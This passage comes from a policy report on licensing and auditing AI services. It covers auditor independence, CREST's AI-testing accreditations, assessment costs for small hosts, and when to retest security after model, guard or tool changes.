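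AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This gives them a real incentive to be strict, but a weaker one if the policy excludes the harm or pays only for the customer's losses, not third parties'. There are also some outside checks. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, reviewed production code, settings and logs in its first such audit, although AIUC itself observed and accredited it.

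People who recommend more auditing may also sell it. Gekker and colleagues ranked audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance among security priorities, and specifications for top-tier adversarial testing second in cost-effectiveness. They disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a company that provides both auditing and adversarial testing. However, independent reviewers checked the paper for bias, and the field seems to lack good protocols.

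A licensor can reduce an auditor's conflicts of interest fairly cheaply by choosing the auditor from an agreed list, paying a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, changing firms every few years, and banning the auditor from selling repairs to the same client. The licensor shouldn't do the whole audit itself, since it may want an excuse to end an unprofitable licence.

The auditor also has to be competent. CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security firms, introduced two schemes with confusingly similar names in July and August 2026. According to Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited*, the July scheme covers firms that use AI in penetration tests, and the August scheme covers security testing of AI. A licensor that wants a firm to test a chatbot's security by attacking it should look for the August accreditation.

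Assessing the mid-sized host might take 220 hours of outside work. At an assumed $250 an hour, that is $55,000, or about 37 cents per monthly user. The same work would cost $27.50 per user at a service with 2,000 users, which is too much. A small service could instead submit a self-declaration and the results of an automated test. The licensor could also pay for one thorough test of a recommended guard. Each small licensee would then only have to prove it was running the same version with the same settings.

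### Testing again after a change

A pass may no longer apply once the licensee replaces the model, even if that happens the day after the test. ETSI (2026) describes one-off audits as "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. In its baseline standard, ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and retesting it.

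Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be wasteful. AIUC suggests a targeted review when a company can show that the change did not affect the rest of the system. It lists events that should trigger one, including a new model version, fine-tuning, changed instructions, new tools, wider permissions and a serious incident.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned weights | Jailbreaks, wrong refusals, tool calls and the list of copies |
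| New guard or threshold | Jailbreaks and wrong refusals |
| New tool or wider permissions | Tool calls and configuration |
| New server or hosting company | Configuration and penetration test |
| Newly reported attack | That attack and close variants |

Regular tests are still necessary because a supplier may update a guard without telling the licensee, and attackers improve even when the system stays the same. A host that changes its model every week can't pay experts for 80 hours each time. It could run the automated attacks and harmless requests before each release, and bring in the experts twice a year or whenever it adds a tool that can move money.
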